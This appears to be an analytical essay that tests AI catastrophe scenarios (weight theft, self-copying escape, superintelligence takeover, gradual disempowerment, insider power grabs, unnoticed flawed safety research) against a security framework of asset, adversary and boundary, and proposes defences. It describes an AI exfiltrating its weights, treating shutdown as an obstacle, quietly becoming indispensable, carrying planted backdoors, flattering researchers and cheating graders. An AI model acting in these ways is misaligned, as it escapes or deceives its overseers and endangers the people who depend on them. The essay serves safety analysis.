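Any security control protects an asset from an adversary at a boundary where the defender can check what passes. This suggests testing each catastrophe people fear from AI by whether a defender can name an asset, an adversary and a defensible boundary. A boundary is defensible here if the defender can close it to the adversary while still letting through what people need, and if the people operating it are on the defender's side. The PocketOS deletion passes this test easily, because a narrower access token would have been enough to defend the boundary.

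None of the six scenarios in the table has happened, so the entries are judgements about how each would work.

| Scenario | Asset | Adversary | Defensible boundary | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone misuses a stolen model | The weights, then whatever the thief attacks | The thief | The servers holding the weights, then the targets' own defences | Good |
| An AI copies itself beyond its developer's reach | The weights, and computers that could run them | The AI | The developer's network | Good until a copy gets out |
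| A superintelligence takes over after people have empowered it | People's ability to stop or correct it | The AI | Only while people withhold power from it | Poor |
| Institutions gradually stop needing people | People's influence over the economy, culture and the state | None | None | Very poor |
| The people who control the AI seize power | Accountable government | The people who run the controls | Only one that somebody else operates | Partial |
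| Nobody notices errors in AI-written safety research | Sound knowledge of how to make AI safe | None | Review, if reviewers can recognise a wrong answer | Very poor |

Model theft fits the test even though companies can't yet stop the most capable states. Some people think preventing human misuse would also prevent misalignment. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a forum essay from before GPT-4, argued that people would use AI for deliberate harm long before an AI caused a catastrophe by accident. It also argued that if developers could stop an AI from doing harm on a cunning adversary's orders, they would almost certainly have stopped it from doing harm by accident. Someone replied that this gets the order backwards, because developers would first have to build an AI that does no harm whoever commands it, which is most of the alignment problem. Securing a model's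 weights protects against theft but doesn't change how the model behaves.

### An AI that copies itself

In an escape scenario, an AI obtains its own weights, moves them to computers that its developer doesn't control, and runs there. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions an agent that escapes and copies itself, and classifies this as a misalignment risk. But security can do a lot to prevent the escape, whatever the AI's goals are.

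An agent rarely needs to read its own weights, because separate software loads them and runs the model while the agent sends and receives text. A rule that no agent's account may open the weights file therefore barely reduces usefulness, unlike most restrictions on an email assistant. The exception is an agent that does AI research, because its job may include training and running models. For such agents, the developer can rely on the limits on outgoing data that it uses against thieves. A blocked attempt to open the file would also be valuable evidence of misalignment, provided somebody acted on the alarm.

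Once a copy runs elsewhere, the developer has no more power over it than over a stolen model. Defenders can still cancel stolen credentials, ask cloud companies to look for the copy, and protect likely targets. But to regain control they would have to find every copy, because any they missed could start again. If there are 20 copies and defenders have an independent 95% chance of finding each one, they have only a 36% chance of finding them all (0.95²⁰).

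Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that the defences that protect power grids and hospitals from human attackers also protect them from a runaway AI. That would limit the damage, but people would still have lost control of the AI. To regain it, they would need some control over the computers the AI could run on. Bensinger and colleagues propose an "off switch" for frontier AI development, under which governments would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who could order a shutdown. Bensinger's group thinks the switch could also help with smaller mishaps, such as AIs that get stuck in loops and slow down the internet. The off switch would replace the developer's boundary with a much larger one, but nobody has built it, and it would do little about a copy on hardware that governments had failed to track.

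### A superintelligence that people chose to empower

As Bensinger and colleagues present it, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's argument is that companies want AI that can complete long, difficult projects, so it has to keep working towards a target when something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish does this within a game, finding a new plan for every obstacle even though it has no feelings about winning. An AI that pursued real projects in this way would treat being switched off or given a new goal as another obstacle, since either would make it less likely to reach its target.

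Bensinger and colleagues also argue that developers can't reliably choose the goal an AI pursues. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. People, for example, evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food because it once led them to good nutrition, but the taste remained after they invented junk food. Similarly, an AI could behave well in training and pursue something else once it had options it didn't have in training. Testing might not reveal this. They compare it to judging whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game when they know others are watching.

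More resources and fewer rivals help with almost any goal. A superintelligence with the wrong goal could therefore destroy humanity without hating anyone, just as builders clear weeds from a construction site. Bensinger and colleagues ask readers to imagine a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. These scientists would do about two centuries of thinking every week, although experiments would slow them down. The institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

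That figure depends heavily on the claim about training. Even if most possible goals would be fatal, training doesn't produce goals at random, and developers might get close enough to the ones they want. But OpenAI's training rewarded cheating that its graders missed, and the resulting agents attacked another company. This is evidence that training can produce unintended behaviour, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would have a fixed and fatal goal.

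The argument applies even if the AI never breaks through a security barrier. Bensinger and colleagues accept that people could make a superintelligence harmless by burying it deep underground with no network connection. But it would then be useless, and companies build AI because they want it to change the world, so they would give it access. A patient AI could make itself indispensable using only properly approved permissions before it showed any hostility. By then, switching it off might also mean switching off hospitals and banks.

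Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI must first prove reliable in less important work, and that existing institutions, such as financial controls and safety regulation, limit what it can do. They concede that one agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause a catastrophe, but see that concentration of power as the bigger problem. They propose decentralisation, spreading AI among many organisations so that no single system becomes indispensable.

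This works against a single badly placed AI, but less well if thousands of organisations use copies of the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that worms spread widely among Windows computers in the 2000s because so many machines shared the same weaknesses. Copies of one model may share goals as well as weaknesses. Using several models would help, although companies train them by similar methods and the models might cooperate. In July, one OpenAI research model used material that agents running on other models had left behind.

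Decentralisation also gives more people the chance to build a superintelligence. Bensinger and colleagues want to stop anyone from building one until scientists agree that it is safe. Their proposal passes the three-part test, because the asset is the hardware, the adversary is anyone who would use it to build a superintelligence, and the boundary runs around the monitored sites. They have the least faith that a superintelligence can be controlled, so they want the most extensive access restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such restrictions can last, because knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce them as training gets cheaper.

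Resilience and decentralisation are good defences against an AI that still depends on people and can't easily replace them. They don't address a superintelligence that can do without people and defeat many separate defences at once. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to that case with a forecast that such an AI is implausible, rather than a way to secure it.

### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that requires neither a hostile AI nor a break-in. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems can't function without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. A café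 sells coffee because customers can pay for it, and most can pay because somebody needs their work.

Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives even dictators a reason to educate their citizens and avoid provoking them too much. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes can more easily ignore their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues fear the same would be true of a state that lives on AI profits.

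Suppose AI comes to do most work better and more cheaply than people. A firm that insists on human staff and close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Employers and students stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which speeds up the replacement. Culture changes too, because AI writes more of what people read and gives them affection and advice they once got from each other. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have little say in what the economy produces or the government does. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford basic necessities.

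Kulveit and colleagues use an example to explain why institutions may fail to correct one another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens could still buy things, but they could have less power over the government because they would rely on it for income and it would no longer depend on them.

In a gradual loss of control, the asset to protect is human influence, which is hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how complex legislation becomes. But there is no adversary. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this scenario as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. There is also no boundary to defend, because organizations adopt AI through ordinary purchases and hiring decisions. Least privilege doesn't help,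 because the danger comes from giving AI the job at all. Aligning each system with its user's wishes wouldn't solve the problem either, because people could lose influence even if every system did exactly what its user asked.

Some gradual scenarios do have attackers. In one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and cyberattacks accumulate until a further shock causes society to collapse. Security measures could prevent some of those harms, so they could help more there than in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario.

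Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so society slides towards catastrophe with little resistance. Jedlička notes that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. If depositors expect a bank to fail, for instance, they withdraw their money and make it fail. The expectation of advanced AI could likewise cause a sudden social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives.

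This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but not to assume that resistance would succeed. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so they become less effective as AI replaces workers. People therefore have the most power to resist at the beginning, when they have lost the least and may see little reason to act. Kulveit and colleagues consider later unrest, but fear that a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress it.

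Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses and the erosion of democracy matter more than an AI takeover, though they doubt that these harms would threaten humanity's existence. They propose protecting the free press and fair labour markets, strengthening social safety nets, and considering a tax on AI companies to support journalism and the arts. They also expect people to remain necessary, because more and more jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and controlling how it does it.

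If "AI as Normal Technology" is right that much of human work will become supervising AI, the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe may never get far. But this is a prediction about the labour market, and it relies partly on the paper's claim that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. That claim gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable, even though people may still have good reasons to want a say in what it does.

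Kulveit and colleagues' own remedies have similar weaknesses. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting the assets that AI may own and taxing AI revenue more heavily. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will have more reason to evade rules that cost them more profit, and countries that keep people in charge may fall behind those that don't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. Resilience is the right kind of response, but it consists mostly of economic policy and democratic reform, and calling all of that security would make the term too broad.

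### When the people who control the AI seize power

Anyone who wants to take over a country has so far needed help from many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an important check on governments, including dictatorships. AI could remove this check by doing their work. The AI wouldn't need goals of its own, because a president, a general or the head of an AI company could supply the plan. An AI that did exactly what its developer wanted would count as aligned in the sense used here.

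Tighter access can make a power grab by insiders more dangerous. If a company keeps the world's most capable model on an isolated network and lets only 20 people use the version without safeguards, the model is very well protected against theft. But if some of those 20 people decide to seize power, nobody outside has a comparable AI to help detect or resist them. Whoever controls the training could also give the model a hidden loyalty, which would spread with every copy that a ministry or an army adopted. Outsiders can't rely on tests to find it, because it has been proved that a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor.

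The American government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed how much power a few people can have over a closely held model. The order was not an attempt to seize power, but the same arrangement could let officials deny advanced AI to their opponents while keeping it for themselves.

Security engineers have long dealt with insiders, so the security framing can explain much of the scenario in which people use AI to seize power unlawfully, if it treats the AI's owners and the government as possible adversaries. A company could require several people to approve any use of a model without safeguards, and send tamper-evident records of its training to outside auditors. It could also train the model to refuse to help anyone seize power unlawfully. This last protection depends on alignment, and the model must sometimes disobey its owner.

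These checks fail if the person seizing power appoints the auditors or can ignore the courts. Companies have so far emphasised different protections. Anthropic's safeguards for its model weights, for example, weren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders. Even a company that could stop such insiders would need a check on the executives who run its security.

Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on decentralisation is most persuasive here. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue for several regulators instead of one, competition among AI companies, and wide access to advanced AI, so that no company or official could monopolise it.

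This answer is still incomplete. It leaves out military AI, which anyone seizing a country might rely on. Competition also helps little if rivals are a few months behind and the leader can act before they catch up. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to give it control over the means of force, after removing many of the people who could restrain it. If the AI was misaligned, it might keep the power for itself. Decentralisation reduces this danger, but it has to come with legal and military checks that work before anyone has a decisive lead.

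### Research errors that nobody notices

Many researchers hope to use AI that is roughly as capable as people to work out how to align a superintelligence. A malicious AI could sabotage that work, but John Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, thinks the more likely disaster is that the AI simply gets the answer wrong and nobody notices. He calls such plausible but faulty work "slop". In this scenario, the company developing the AI accepts the slop, builds the superintelligence and discovers the mistake too late, if at all.

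This can happen even if the AI hides nothing and never leaves its sandbox. It might flatter the researchers by agreeing with their favourite ideas. If they ask it to criticise its own proposal, it might give a convincing defence instead, because persuading a particular team is easier than solving the problem. Even if someone examines the AI and correctly concludes that it isn't scheming, its answer could still be wrong. Researchers also can't test the answer on a superintelligence without taking the risk they are trying to avoid.

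Suppose 30% of an AI's proposed solutions are sound, and reviewers accept 95% of the sound ones but also 60% of the unsound ones. Out of 100 proposals, they accept about 28 sound ones and 42 unsound ones, so a solution that passes review is more likely to be unsound than sound. Wentworth adds that there may be several generations of AI between the first useful one and a superintelligence, and each has to help make the next one safe. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is only 59%.

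In the three-part test, the asset is sound knowledge, there is no adversary, and the only boundary is a review that may miss a wrong answer. An access restriction can keep the AI from changing the researchers' files, but it doesn't block the AI's conclusions, because the researchers want them and will bring them in themselves.

In a reply to Wentworth's post, Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of AI control research, accepts that control has limits but isn't convinced that it deserves less than about 20% of safety research effort. Shlegeris argues that preventing an early AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research would reduce the danger in many possible futures. An escaped AI might pressure developers into building a superintelligence they would otherwise have avoided. Shlegeris also wants control research to find ways to get useful work from AIs that are trying to sabotage that work.

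These are good reasons to fund control research, but they don't address Wentworth's main argument. Shlegeris says getting useful research from an AI that isn't scheming falls outside the field of AI control. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their main disagreement but hadn't properly debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be unlikely or relatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

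Abram Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, finds Wentworth's scenario plausible and suggests that it gives alignment researchers and people who make AI more capable a shared interest in reducing the number of convincing mistakes AI produces. But a commenter on Wentworth's post worried that techniques for getting better research out of AI would speed up work on superintelligence at least as much as work on its safety. In that case, safety researchers might be no closer to catching up.

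Decentralisation could partly address this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers will have the deep access that safety research needs. More outside access would allow more independent checks. If a proposal needed approval from three independent reviewers, each as accurate as the one in the example, about 63% of accepted proposals would be sound instead of 40%. But the improvement would be much smaller if the reviewers shared blind spots or used the same AI.

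Machine-checked proofs could eliminate some errors, but only where researchers can state precisely what they want to prove. For other errors, the best security advice is to treat every solution as possibly wrong and keep other defences in place. That works if the next AI is still weak enough for those defences to contain it. If it isn't, the remaining option for the company developing it is to delay building it while outside researchers look for mistakes, but a company that fears losing its lead may not wait.
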